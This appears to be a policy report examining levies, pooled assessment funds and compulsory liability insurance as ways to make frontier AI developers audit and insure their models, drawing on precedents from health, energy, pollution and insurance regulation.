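Most frontier developers are American, so a foreign government that charged them a levy could expect a similar response. The developers could also refuse to offer a model in that country. Residents would lose access, as Canadians did when Meta blocked news on its platforms, but they would still face much of the risk because someone abroad could use the model to build a weapon or attack a computer network.

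### Maryland's law for one company

In January 2006, Maryland's legislature overrode the governor's veto of a bill requiring companies with at least 10,000 workers in the state to spend 8% of payroll on health care or pay the state the difference. A company with a $300 million payroll that spent 7% of it on health care would have owed $3 million.

Only four employers were that large. Johns Hopkins University had a lower target because it was a non-profit, and it met that target. The defence company Northrop Grumman secured a change in how the state would count its payroll. Giant Food, a supermarket chain with a unionised workforce, already spent enough and supported the bill. That left Walmart, a competitor of Giant Food, which had about 16,000 workers in Maryland.

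A retail trade association that included Walmart sued, and a federal court struck down the law before the state had collected anything. An appeals court upheld the ruling in *Retail Industry Leaders Association v. Fielder* (2007). The federal law ERISA largely prevents states from regulating employee benefits, so that a national company can have one plan for the whole country.

Maryland argued that it wasn't regulating benefits, because Walmart could pay the state instead. The majority answered that no reasonable employer would do that, since Walmart could spend the same money on better health cover for its own workers and gain some loyalty in return. The court therefore treated the law as an order to provide benefits. One of the three judges disagreed and thought Walmart had a real choice.

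A different appeals court upheld San Francisco's similar rule in 2008. Paying was a realistic alternative there because the money went towards health care for the employer's own workers.

Maryland's experience matters for state AI laws. If Congress stopped states from imposing audit duties, as the July text of the FRONTIER Act would, a state might let developers choose between an audit and a levy. A court could well ask whether any sensible developer would pay the levy, so one high enough to make every developer choose the audit would be the easiest to strike down.

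### Applying the engine formula to an AI audit

Suppose a regulator used the EPA's method to set a levy for Ash, Birch and Cedar, the hypothetical developers. Cedar would save $400 million by skipping its audit, mostly because it could launch five weeks earlier. The EPA's method uses a figure close to the highest cost in the industry, so the levy would be about $400 million for all three developers. Ash and Birch would choose the audit. Cedar would gain nothing by paying the levy in the first year and would lose money by paying it in later years.

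This avoids the hardest part of setting a levy, which is valuing the harm. The regulator would need to know what a few weeks' head start is worth. Cedar's rivals would readily provide estimates, but these could be badly wrong because customers who choose a product in those weeks may stay for years.

The more serious problem is that harm can occur while a company pays instead of complying. The EPA could wait for Navistar because a year or two of extra pollution from one maker's engines had only a small effect on the air. Cedar's audit, by contrast, would have prevented $1 billion of expected harm, and that harm could occur in the first year. The upper limit is therefore the most useful part of the engine rules for AI. A developer might be allowed to pay when its audit is late or incomplete, but only after its model has passed tests for the most dangerous capabilities.

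## Where the money goes

A levy costs the firm that pays it the same amount whether the money goes to the government, a fund or the firm's competitors. But where the money goes can change what other firms do. It can also change the payer's own choice between paying and complying, if complying would entitle it to a share of what others pay.

### Returning the money to suppliers that comply

Since 2002, the United Kingdom's Renewables Obligation has required companies that supply electricity to homes and businesses either to support renewable generation or to pay. The scheme closed to new power stations by 2019 but runs until 2037. The *Renewables Obligation Annual Report* (2026), from the energy regulator Ofgem, explains how it works.

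1. Ofgem gives certificates to renewable power stations for the electricity they generate.
2. Suppliers buy the certificates and hand them in to Ofgem. In 2024–25, a supplier in Great Britain needed 0.491 certificates for each megawatt-hour it sold.
3. A supplier pays the buy-out price for each certificate it is missing.
4. Ofgem deducts its administration costs and returns the rest of the buy-out money to suppliers, in proportion to the certificates they handed in.

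A supplier that hands in a certificate therefore avoids the buy-out price and also gets a share of what other suppliers paid.

| | 2024–25 |
|---|---|
| Certificates required | 119.5 million |
| Certificates handed in | 105.9 million (88.6%) |
| Buy-out price | £64.73 |
| Money paid in, including late payments and interest | £862.3 million |
| Money returned to suppliers | £851.5 million |
| Money returned per certificate | £8.04 |

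Each certificate was worth £72.77 to a supplier, which avoided the £64.73 buy-out price and received £8.04. Most of this value goes to the power stations. They can charge close to £72.77 for a certificate, because a supplier that pays that much and gets £8.04 back has spent £64.73, the same as the buy-out price.

The value of a certificate rises when certificates are scarce. If every supplier paid what it owed and administration were free, the value would be:

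Value of a certificate = buy-out price × certificates required ÷ certificates handed in

For 2024–25, this gives £73.09. Administration costs and unpaid bills made the actual figure 32p lower. If suppliers had handed in only half as many certificates, each would have been worth about twice as much.

This helps investors, because a shortage of renewable power raises the reward for building more. The government also sets the requirement 10% above the expected supply of certificates, so that their value doesn't collapse. But the arrangement keeps the total cost at about £7.7 billion however much renewable electricity the power stations generate. An ordinary buy-out price limits what a country spends when compliance turns out to be expensive, whereas here the same money goes to fewer power stations.

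Suppliers have passed this cost on to their customers. From April 2026, general taxation covers up to 75% of households' share, according to Energy UK (2026), the industry's trade association.

### When a supplier can't pay

Suppliers have until the end of August to pay for the year that ended in March. They collect the money from customers throughout that year, and a supplier in financial trouble may spend it before payment is due.

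The suppliers Rebel Energy and Tomato Energy went out of business in 2025 and left about £23.3 million unpaid, so suppliers that had complied got less money back. If the shortfall had reached £79 million in England and Wales, or £7.9 million in Scotland, Ofgem would have charged the remaining suppliers extra to cover it. Utility Week's *RO mutualisation avoided for first time since 2017* reports that 2022–23 was the first year in six without such a charge.

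The same could happen with AI developers, since some spend heavily for years before making a profit. A regulator could avoid most of the problem by collecting the levy before a model's release instead of months after the end of the year.

### Returning an audit levy to developers

Suppose a regulator gave the audit levy to the developers that had the audit. In the earlier example, an audit costs Ash $20 million, Birch $80 million and Cedar $400 million. With a levy of $100 million, Cedar pays it and the other two receive $50 million each. Ash makes a $30 million profit from the audit.

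The refund lowers the levy needed to make Birch choose the audit. A levy of $54 million is enough, because Birch receives half of Cedar's payment, which reduces the net cost of its audit to $53 million. Without the refund, the levy would have to exceed $80 million.

Cedar's choice doesn't change. If Cedar had the audit too, nobody would pay the levy and there would be no money to share, so Cedar would still choose the audit only if the levy were more than $400 million. Cedar might dislike giving money to competitors, but $100 million is only 0.2% of its revenue.

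A refund would also weaken the pressure from rivals. Rivals of the engine maker Navistar might have been less eager to sue if they had been receiving its payments. Ash and Birch would each lose $50 million if Cedar began to comply.

### Spending the money on cutting pollution

Norway has taxed emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx) since 2007. A company can avoid the tax by joining an agreement between the government and 15 business organisations. It then pays a lower charge into the NOx Fund. The business organisations run the fund, which gives companies grants to cut their emissions.

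In 2016, Norway's NOx tax was 19 kroner per kilogram. *Emission reductions through the Norwegian NOx Fund* (Johnsen, 2016) lists the fund's rates as 11 kroner for oil and gas producers and 4 kroner for shipping and other industries. Johnsen, the fund's managing director, reported that 861 companies had joined and were paying in about 650 million kroner a year. Grants cover up to 80% of the cost of an investment, according to DNV, which checks the fund's spending.

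Suppose a ferry emits 100 tonnes of NOx a year, and that equipment costing 5 million kroner would remove 80 tonnes of it.

| | Full tax | NOx Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly charge before the investment | 1.9 million kroner | 400,000 kroner |
| Owner's share of the investment | 5 million kroner | 1 million kroner |
| Yearly saving from the investment | 1.52 million kroner | 320,000 kroner |
| Time to recover the cost | 3.3 years | 3.1 years |

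The investment pays for itself in about the same time either way, but under the fund the owner risks only 1 million kroner if the equipment doesn't work. The fund gives owners less reason to make cuts that need no equipment. A captain who reduces emissions by sailing more slowly saves the owner 4 kroner per kilogram instead of 19.

The agreement also sets a ceiling on the members' total emissions for each two-year period. For 2026–27, the ceiling is 161,000 tonnes. If emissions exceed a ceiling by more than 3%, all members must pay part of the tax they had escaped. EFTA Surveillance Authority's *Prolongation of the temporary NOx tax exemption* (2024) gives the formula:

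Fee per kilogram = 15 × percentage by which emissions exceed the ceiling × tax rate

If emissions are 4% too high, for example, each member pays 60% of the normal tax for both years. In the final period, 2026–27, any excess triggers the fee. Even companies that have cut their own emissions must pay, so members have a reason to make sure the fund spends its money well.

Norway had promised to cut its NOx emissions to 23% below their 2005 level by 2020. It reached that target in 2016, according to *The operation of the Norwegian NOX Fund and its inspiration*. This doesn't show how much of the cut the fund caused, because national emissions also depend on newer cars and on how much oil and gas the country produces, and some companies would have bought cleaner equipment without a grant.

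The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which checks Norway's state subsidies, concluded that the fund cuts emissions more than the tax alone would. It relied largely on the Norwegian government's analysis of investments that companies would not make under the tax alone. The analysis is reasonable evidence about the value of grants, but the government was seeking approval for its own scheme.

The Norwegian authorities also considered letting companies trade NOx permits. They decided that a market probably wouldn't work, because a few large emitters could influence the price. Trading among ten AI developers would have the same weakness.

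An AI regulator could adapt the idea of spending the levy on the problem itself by using half of Cedar's $100 million levy to audit the same model after launch. The audit costs $50 million, excluding the cost of delaying the launch. Cedar would then have paid to postpone the audit rather than avoid it. The public would still be exposed to an unaudited model for at least five weeks, and the regulator would need legal power to access the model.

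### A tax discount for meeting negotiated targets

Britain offered companies a similar discount on an energy tax but required less in return. The Climate Change Levy, introduced in 2001, added about 15% to a typical business's energy bill. Plants in certain industries could get 80% off the levy by signing a Climate Change Agreement, which set a target for their energy use or carbon emissions. Trade associations negotiated each industry's targets with the government.

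Martin, de Preux and Wagner (2014), in *The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing*, tested whether the targets made up for the discount. Plants that signed were larger and used more energy than those that didn't, so comparing the two groups directly would have been misleading. Instead, they used the eligibility rules, which let a plant sign only if an older pollution law covered its activity, however much energy it used. Makers of glass containers could get the discount, for instance, while glass recyclers could not, although both use a lot of energy.

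The main sample covered 6,886 plants up to 2004, with detailed fuel records for 1,079. Compared with plants on the discount, plants that paid the full tax cut energy spending as a share of output by about 18% and electricity use by 22.6%. The discount was supposed to prevent job losses, lost revenue and plant closures, but Martin and colleagues found that paying the full tax had no significant effect on any of these. The estimates for jobs and revenue are imprecise, so they don't rule out small losses. The discount cost the government about £366 million in 2003.

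The effect on carbon emissions is less certain. The best direct estimate is a cut of 8.4%, but its margin of error includes zero, partly because the data on fuels other than electricity are noisy.

The dispute is over why the discounted plants did less. Martin and colleagues argue that the targets were too easy:

- By 2002, the industries reported saving 4.5 million tonnes of carbon a year, when their target was 2.5 million by 2010. More than half of the saving came from a collapse in steel production.
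- Industries could choose the year from which to measure progress. More than two-thirds picked a year before 2000, so they could count improvements they had already made.
- A plant that missed its target kept the discount if its industry as a whole succeeded. About 250 sites or groups of sites benefited from this in 2004.

The government had expected energy efficiency to improve by only 4.8% over the decade without the agreements, so a target of 11% looked demanding. Other forecasts of the improvement without the agreements were 9.5% and 11.5%.

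Ekins and Etheridge (2006) concluded instead that the package saved more carbon than the full tax would have without a discount. They suggested that setting targets had made managers measure their energy use and notice cheap ways to reduce it. This may have happened in some plants, but their conclusion depends on official savings figures that the easy baselines inflated. If the effect had been large, the discounted plants should have cut their energy use at least as much as the others, but the plant data show that they cut it less.

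Frontier developers could negotiate easy targets in the same way, since they know far more than officials about what they would have done anyway. The easiest target would be a safety framework the developer had written itself.

### Charges that pay for oversight

Governments can also charge a small group of companies for the cost of regulating them. Paying these supervisory fees doesn't exempt a dangerous firm from its duties, but governments still have to decide how to divide the cost among the companies.

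Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can impose special rules on technology companies with "strategic market status", meaning entrenched power in a digital market. It expects this work to cost about £20 million a year and recovers most of that through a levy. In *The SMS Levy Rules consultation* (2025), the CMA considered dividing the cost by turnover, by the number of markets in which each company has the status, or equally between companies. It chose equal shares because they are simple, predictable and easily affordable for every company large enough to qualify.

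The CMA calculates each company's share of the levy month by month. In its example, the levy is £18 million, or £1.5 million a month. Companies A and B have the status all year, C gains it in the seventh month and D in the eighth. A and B each pay £6.875 million, C pays £2.375 million and D pays £1.875 million.

Companies objected that the first few to receive the status would pay for the whole system, and some wanted the right to appoint auditors to check the costs. The CMA refused, according to *The SMS Levy Rules* (2025), its summary of the responses. It pointed out that the levy goes to the Treasury and that the government sets the CMA's budget separately. The CMA therefore can't increase its income by giving more companies the status or charging them more.

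The European Union charges very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, for the cost of supervising them under its Digital Services Act. Each platform's fee depends on its number of users, but the fee rules cap what a company pays at 0.05% of its worldwide net income (European Commission, 2023). A company that makes no profit therefore pays nothing.

Platforms count their users in different ways, so for the 2023 fees the Commission made its own estimates using data from two outside firms. Meta and TikTok sued. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the EU's General Court accepted that the Commission could use one method for all platforms. But it held that the method belonged in a delegated act, a type of regulation that the European Parliament and national governments can block, and not in an annex to each company's fee decision. The court annulled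 TikTok's fee decision and, on the same day, Meta's.

The companies got no immediate refund. The court found nothing wrong with the duty to pay, and it worried that repaying the fees would leave the Commission without money for supervision. It kept the decisions in effect while the Commission corrected the procedure, for no more than 12 months after the judgments became final.

The fees are tiny for the companies involved. Meta expected a fee of €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). That is less than 0.01% of its revenue. Even so, Meta, TikTok, Google, Amazon and the adult site Stripchat have brought new cases. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that these cases concern how the Commission counts users and calculates profits across a corporate group.

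A government that charges frontier developers should therefore put the full formula in the law and base it on figures that are hard to dispute. Equal shares would be easiest to defend among the largest developers. A limit based on profit would be a poor choice because it would exempt developers that are losing money.

### A pooled fund for assessing AI models

Government fees mostly pay for officials. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a voluntary fund to pay outside assessors, who may currently depend on money from the companies they examine.

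Frontier developers would provide most of the money for the AI Assessment Fund, and philanthropists could add to it. Koivula and Tlaie suggest, as an example, that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. This comes to about $10 million for a company that spends $19 billion and $50 million for one that spends $100 billion. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the companies together and provide the initial funding.

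An independent non-profit organisation would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide who qualifies as an assessor, choose one for each company and pay the bill. It would also move assessors between companies after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference.

If Cedar hired its own assessor, it could respond to a damaging report by hiring someone else the next year. When the fund pays the assessor, Cedar has no contract to withdraw, and the assessor's future income depends on the fund. The fund has a reason to value accurate work because inaccurate reports would damage its credibility.

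Basing contributions on total spending on computing, whether owned or rented, would be fairer than basing them on capital spending. Capital spending does grow with the industry, and unlike a levy on profit, a levy on capital spending would also apply to companies that are losing money. But a developer that rents its computing power may have little capital spending of its own, and so would contribute little.

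### Does the fund still depend on the developers' consent?

As proposed, the fund would still let developers put pressure on assessments, because they could stop paying. Suppose one company spends $100 billion and five others spend $20 billion each. If each contributes 0.05% of its spending, the largest pays $50 million and the others pay $10 million each, so half of the fund's income comes from one company. If that company threatened to leave after a harsh report, the fund's managers might choose a gentler assessor the next time. The assessor would be less exposed to pressure than under a direct contract with the developer, but the fund's managers would now be exposed to it.

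Contracts could reduce this risk. For example, developers could commit to contributing for five years, and the fund could build a reserve large enough to survive the loss of its biggest contributor. But a developer could still refuse to let an assessor examine its model, and then the fund's money would be of little use.

Following Norway's example, a government could make joining a voluntary fund attractive by charging developers 0.2% of their spending on AI and exempting those that pay 0.05% into the fund and give its assessors full access. A company that spent $100 billion a year on AI would save $150 million a year by joining.

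That would probably be enough if the assessment didn't delay the company's products. If assessors had to finish before launch, a developer like Cedar, which would lose $350 million from a five-week delay, would pay the full charge rather than be assessed. To include such a company, the government would have to require it both to pay and to give assessors access, though it could still let the fund choose the assessors.

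## How compulsory insurance is meant to reduce harm, and when it has

A developer pays a levy for skipping a duty, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Under liability law, it pays only for actual harm, and only up to what it can afford. Lawmakers use mandatory insurance to try to cover some of the shortfall by requiring the firm to pay annual premiums for harm it might cause.

### Shavell's theory

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out much of the theory. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million of assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars of damage, but the company can lose only $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that isn't worth the risk, and spend too little on running it safely.

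The company also has little reason to buy insurance. Suppose a company with $30,000 might cause $100,000 of harm. If it bought full cover, 70% of the premium would pay for the $70,000 it could not have paid anyway. Those least able to pay their victims are therefore the least likely to insure, which is the main argument for requiring them to.

The problem is less severe where firms are liable only for negligence. A firm that takes proper care then owes nothing, so even one with modest assets may find care worthwhile.

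The theory uses four quantities:

- x is what the firm spends on care.
- p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises.
- h is the harm an accident would cause.
- y is the value of the firm's assets.

If a firm spends x on care, it has a probability p(x) of causing harm h. Society does best if the firm chooses the x that minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But a firm whose assets y are less than h can lose only y, so it minimises x + p(x)y. Each reduction in the probability of harm saves the firm less than it saves society, so the firm spends too little on care.

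*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) models a law that lets people take part in a risky activity only if their assets and insurance cover together reach a required sum, z. If the insurer can observe how much they spend on care, x, it charges p(x), the probability of an accident, for each dollar of cover. Anyone who has to buy cover then chooses x to minimise x + p(x)z. When z equals h, the harm an accident would cause, this is also the total cost to society, so they take the socially optimal amount of care.

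Suppose someone with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, lowering that chance to 0.9% saves them $100 a year on average. If they carry $500,000 of cover, the same reduction also cuts their premium from $5,000 to $4,500.

For individuals, the best level of compulsory cover may be less than the full harm they could cause, because some people with a good reason to take part in the activity couldn't afford the premium for full cover. Firms can often borrow against future profits, so Shavell favours requiring full cover for them if insurers can observe how much care they take.

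The argument for compulsory insurance applies mainly when a firm harms outsiders. When a firm's own customers bear the risk, they can refuse to buy an unsafe product or pay more for a safer one, and Shavell finds that insurance requirements tend to do more harm than good in that case.

### When the insurer can't see care

If the insurer can't see how careful a policyholder is, compulsory cover can make accidents more likely. In an example adapted from Shavell's, a builder with $50,000 might cause $100,000 of damage. Spending $2,490 on care would cut the chance of this from 15% to 10%. Without insurance, taking care reduces the builder's expected loss by 5% of $50,000, or $2,500, which is more than the care costs, so the builder takes care.

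Now suppose the law requires the builder's assets and insurance cover to total $90,000. The insurer can't tell whether the builder is careful, so it assumes the builder is careless and charges about $7,000 for $47,000 of cover. The builder then has only $43,000 left to lose. Taking care would save the builder 5% of that on average, or $2,150, which is less than care costs, so the builder stops taking care and the chance of an accident rises back to 15%.

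Full cover would make this worse, because a builder who insured the whole $100,000 at a fixed premium would lose nothing in an accident and have no financial reason to take any care.

Insurers can usually check equipment more easily than behaviour. In Shavell's nuclear example, an insurer might be able to confirm that a company had installed a safety device but struggle to tell how well it trained its operators. The company would then have less reason to spend on training.

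In such cases, lawmakers may do better to require firms to hold a minimum level of assets and not accept insurance as a substitute, because the firm's own money is then at stake. They could also ban liability insurance, as the Soviet Union did, apparently because officials feared it would make people careless.

The choice may change if care limits the damage from an accident instead of making one less likely. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, rework Shavell's model for this case and reach different conclusions, including that it may be best to ban judgment-proof people from the activity. AI developers can take both kinds of care, by testing a model before release to make an accident less likely and by being able to shut it down quickly to limit the damage.

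### A $1 trillion loss

Even if an insurer can observe a developer's care perfectly, a small policy does little to reduce harm. Suppose a developer with $100 billion of assets has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. It could halve that chance by spending $200 million a year on care.

| | Loss in an accident | Yearly saving from the extra care |
|---|---|---|
| Society | $1 trillion | $500 million |
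| The developer | $100 billion | $50 million |
| An insurer with a $2 billion policy limit | $2 billion | $1 million |

The care is worth $300 million a year more to society than it costs. But the developer would spend $200 million to save itself $50 million, so it has no financial reason to take that care. Even if the insurer observed the care and passed on its whole saving as a lower premium, the developer would gain only $51 million, far less than the $200 million cost.

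The care would be financially worthwhile only if the developer and its insurer together had at least $400 billion at stake, so the developer would need $300 billion of cover on top of its own $100 billion. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that the most cover any company can buy is about $20 billion.

The requirement might not lead the developer to buy insurance. The kind of law Shavell describes counts assets as well as insurance, and the developer's assets would cover a $2 billion requirement fifty times over, so it would buy none.

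If the law required a policy anyway, the developer might become less careful about smaller accidents. The insurer would pay for a $1 billion accident that the developer would otherwise have paid for itself, so the developer would have less reason to prevent one unless the premium reflected its precautions.

Cover that is smaller than a firm's own assets therefore doesn't cure judgment-proofness.

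### Overconfidence, racing and shared research

Trout also doubts that judgment-proofness is the main reason to insure the largest developers, and concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay a $20 billion bill without going bankrupt. This is a good test of how much insurance could add, but it doesn't show that the companies could pay for the worst harm they might cause, since a $1 trillion loss would exceed the net assets of any of the four.

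Trout was less sure about start-ups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which investors valued at about $300 billion and $60 billion in early 2025. Either might be able to raise more money to pay a $20 billion bill, but only if the accident didn't scare investors off.

The paper's main argument is that developers have other reasons to take too little care, and that insurers can correct some of them.

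- People often treat very small probabilities as zero, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. Insurers estimate risks for a living, and their regulators make them prepare for rare losses. In the European Union, an insurer must hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving the year.
- Developers are racing for customers, so one that delays a launch for safety may lose sales to a rival. An insurer has no stake in which of its policyholders wins.
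- A developer that pays for safety research bears the full cost, while its rivals can copy many of the results. An insurer that covers most of the industry would benefit from fewer claims across all of it. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that crash-tests cars for a similar reason.

Trout sees less need for insurers when the victims are customers, since developers already lose business when their products are unreliable. The case for insurers is strongest for rare, very large accidents that hurt people who aren't customers.

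Some evidence suggests that developers neglect these risks. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers said safety research should get more priority, along with reports of developers rushing tests for dangerous capabilities. This evidence doesn't show that an insurer would do better.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up that would gain from a larger market. Trout (2026) states in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that the research was complete before Trout joined the company and that the company did not fund it.

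### Trout's test for moral hazard

According to Trout, insurance reduces harm if insurers add more care than policyholders drop because someone else will pay. This is possible only if policyholders were taking too little care to begin with.

Suppose a developer ought to spend $100 million a year on safety but is overconfident and spends $40 million. Once insured, it cuts this by $15 million, but the insurer requires another $35 million of precautions. Spending rises to $60 million, so the insurance has helped. If the developer had instead been spending $95 million, the same cut would leave it at $80 million, and the insurer might find only $5 million of further precautions worth requiring, so insurance would have reduced safety spending to $85 million.

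How much extra care an insurer demands depends on how much it stands to lose. In the $1 trillion example, the insurer saves only $1 million a year if the developer halves the risk, so it has little reason to demand a $200 million precaution. It might demand precautions that cost somewhat more than it expects to save, because large, unpredictable losses require it to hold expensive capital in reserve. An insurer could still be useful if an overconfident developer had overlooked cheap precautions.

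Trout also acknowledges that accurate premiums alone wouldn't slow a race between developers. A developer that expects to gain $1 billion by launching early will accept a slightly higher premium. For insurance to slow the race, the insurer has to refuse cover to any developer that doesn't meet a minimum standard, and the law has to bar uninsured developers from operating.

### The insurer's tools

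Insurers' main tools against moral hazard are risk-based premiums, inspections and deductibles (the part of each loss that the policyholder pays). Insurers can also make cover conditional on particular safeguards, and refuse a claim if the policyholder didn't maintain them.

These tools have to fit the policyholder. A $5,000 deductible matters to a small petrol station, but a developer with $50 billion of revenue would hardly notice a $5 million one. And if an insurer refuses a claim, the victims may get nothing.

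### Underground fuel tanks

The most detailed evidence that pricing matters comes from American petrol stations. Their underground steel tanks often rust and leak fuel into drinking water. Since the late 1980s, the federal government has required most tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover per leak, from a private insurer or a state fund.

Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a fund. Owners typically paid about $100 a year per tank, whatever its condition, and a tax on petrol covered most of the cost. The funds in Michigan and Illinois ran out of money by the mid-1990s. Illinois raised its petrol tax to rescue its fund, but Michigan closed its own, so owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995.

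Private insurers charged according to risk. One charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, and raised the premium by 10% to 20% after a leak. Some refused to cover the worst tanks. Over 30 years, the lower premiums on a double-walled tank saved its owner more than $5,300 in present value, while the tank cost about $3,000 more to buy, so an owner replacing a tank in Michigan had a good reason to choose the safer one.

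Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared the three states before and after Michigan's change.

| Leaks a year per 100 facilities | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's. Across about 26,000 facilities, that is about 400 fewer leaks a year, or more than 3,000 over eight years. At $125,000 per clean-up, Michigan avoided about $400 million in costs.

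Yin and colleagues considered other explanations for the difference. Michigan did not close more stations than its neighbours. In both Michigan and Illinois, the share of facilities still in use fell by about 56 percentage points between 1990 and 2003. Owners with private insurance might have hidden more leaks to avoid higher premiums, but they risked a fine of $11,000 a day, and buyers usually test a site before buying it.

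Only one state switched, so anything else that changed in Michigan around the same time could have contributed. Michigan also started with the highest leak rate, so it had the most room to improve. But its rate was above Illinois's in every year up to 1995 and below it in most years afterwards, which fits the change in insurance well.

The tank study compares risk-priced insurance with flat-fee insurance, and it supports Shavell's condition that compulsory cover works better when the price depends on care. It doesn't show whether owners with private cover were more careful than they would have been with no insurance.

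Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that insurance can work where fines and safety rules don't. Small firms that own underground storage tanks can escape a large fine by going bankrupt, and they often ignore tank management rules. An insurer collects its premium before anything goes wrong, so owners can't avoid it by going bankrupt later.

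### Oil and gas wells in Texas

Small oil companies can avoid clean-up costs in the same way. When a well stops producing, the operator is supposed to plug it so that oil, gas and salt water don't leak into the groundwater. An operator with few assets may go bankrupt and leave the state to plug the well.

From late 2001, Texas required well operators to obtain a bond. Most had previously been able to pay a small annual fee instead. The bonding company promises to pay the state up to a fixed sum if the operator abandons its wells. It can then try to recover the money from the operator, so it has a strong reason to check the operator's finances before issuing the bond. An operator with up to 10 wells needed a $25,000 bond, one with 11 to 99 wells needed $50,000, and one with 100 or more needed $250,000.

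Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to track operators as the rule took effect for each one. About one operator in twenty left the industry, and those that left tended to have worse environmental records. Small operators produced less, and larger companies with better records took over most of the production they gave up. Among small operators, the number of abandoned wells fell by well over half, and violations of groundwater protection rules also fell.

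This is better evidence than the tank study on whether compulsory cover helps at all, because most of the operators had no bond before. It also shows that cover can reduce harm without an insurer teaching anyone to be safer, since much of the improvement came from pushing out companies that couldn't get a bond or didn't think their wells were worth the cost of one.

The bonds were small, only $1,000 per well for an operator with 50 wells, but they mattered to companies with almost no assets to lose. A $250,000 bond would make no difference to a large oil company, and Boomhower found that the rule mainly changed what small operators did.

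### Compulsory car insurance

Compulsory car insurance seems to have increased traffic deaths. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) covers all 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, a period when many states made insurance compulsory.

States with more insured drivers may differ in other ways, such as income, so Cohen and Dehejia studied changes in insurance caused by the new laws. They estimate that each one-percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raised traffic deaths by about 2%. They also found that deaths rose by about 6% in states that adopted no-fault laws, which limit drivers' liability for accidents.

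The 2% estimate looks too high. If the newly insured drivers had previously caused their proportionate share of deaths, they would have had to become three times as dangerous to account for it. Uninsured drivers were probably more dangerous than average to begin with, and some may have driven more once they were insured, but even so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

The direction of the effect fits Shavell's theory. Car insurers in those years knew a driver's age, car and accident record, but could hardly tell whether the driver was speeding. Some insurers now use devices that record how people drive, which may have reduced the problem.

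Insurers have had more success making the cars themselves safer, since a car's design is easy to inspect. According to Trout, insurers' crash ratings and lobbying for airbags contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. Better roads, medical care and drink-driving laws also contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to insurers.

These laws also exist to compensate victims, which might justify a modest increase in accidents, so the adverse result doesn't mean that states should repeal them. But a law can ensure compensation without making anyone safer.

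### Pollution cover in China

China began testing pollution liability insurance in the mid-2000s. *Environmental Pollution Liability Insurance in China* (Feng, Mol and colleagues, 2014) reports that by 2012, 14 provinces and cities had run trials and more than ten insurers had entered the market.

Few polluters wanted the policies, which covered a narrow range of losses and had high premiums. Insurers also paid out only a small share of what they collected. In 2013, the government issued guidance calling for compulsory cover in high-risk industries, such as those that handle heavy metals, but it had no national law to enforce the requirement.

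An insurer with few claims has little reason to work on prevention. If it pays out 10 yuan for every 100 yuan of premiums, halving the number of accidents saves it only 5 yuan, and inspections could easily cost more.

The effect of this insurance on pollution would also be hard to measure. China was tightening its environmental enforcement over the same period, often in the same industries, so a fall in pollution among insured companies could have come from either the insurance or the enforcement. The trials are more useful as evidence of how a weak requirement can produce insurance policies that neither side values much.

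### The sceptics

Abraham and Schwarcz (2022), in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm but argue that supporters overstate how often. They point to insurers' incentives and lack of information.

Competition can make insurers less demanding, because a customer who is asked to take expensive precautions may switch to a rival that doesn't require them. Some insurers also underprice risky policies to gain market share. Competition can discourage research as well, because an insurer that pays to develop a better safeguard can't easily stop its rivals from recommending it.

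Insurers also pay for a company's legal liability, which can be much smaller than the harm it causes. If a company causes $100 million of harm but its lawyers keep the damages down to $10 million, the insurer saves $90 million without preventing any harm. After cyberattacks, for instance, insurers have sometimes provided lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings even with the hacked company.

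Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, compare insurers to regulators, because both have to work out which safety measures are worthwhile and monitor whether people follow them. Supporters of compulsory insurance point to insurers that have changed whole industries. Trout gives the example of American workplaces, where injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945 after states made employers liable for injuries and insurers sent in safety engineers. The decline is weak evidence on its own, since machinery and the kinds of work people did were also changing.

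Trout accepts much of the sceptics' case and proposes ways to address the problems they raise. Disclosure laws would make it harder to hide evidence. If developers were liable for certain catastrophes whether or not they had been negligent, their insurers would have less to gain from arguing about fault. An insurer that covered the whole industry would keep the benefit of its own research and wouldn't have to compete by lowering its standards.

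Trout also replies that premiums can help even if insurers can't judge how careful a particular developer is. A premium that rose as a company deployed its models more widely would discourage it from expanding too quickly. This seems right in principle, but the premium would have to be large to affect a fast-growing company. A careful developer would also pay as much as a careless one of the same size.

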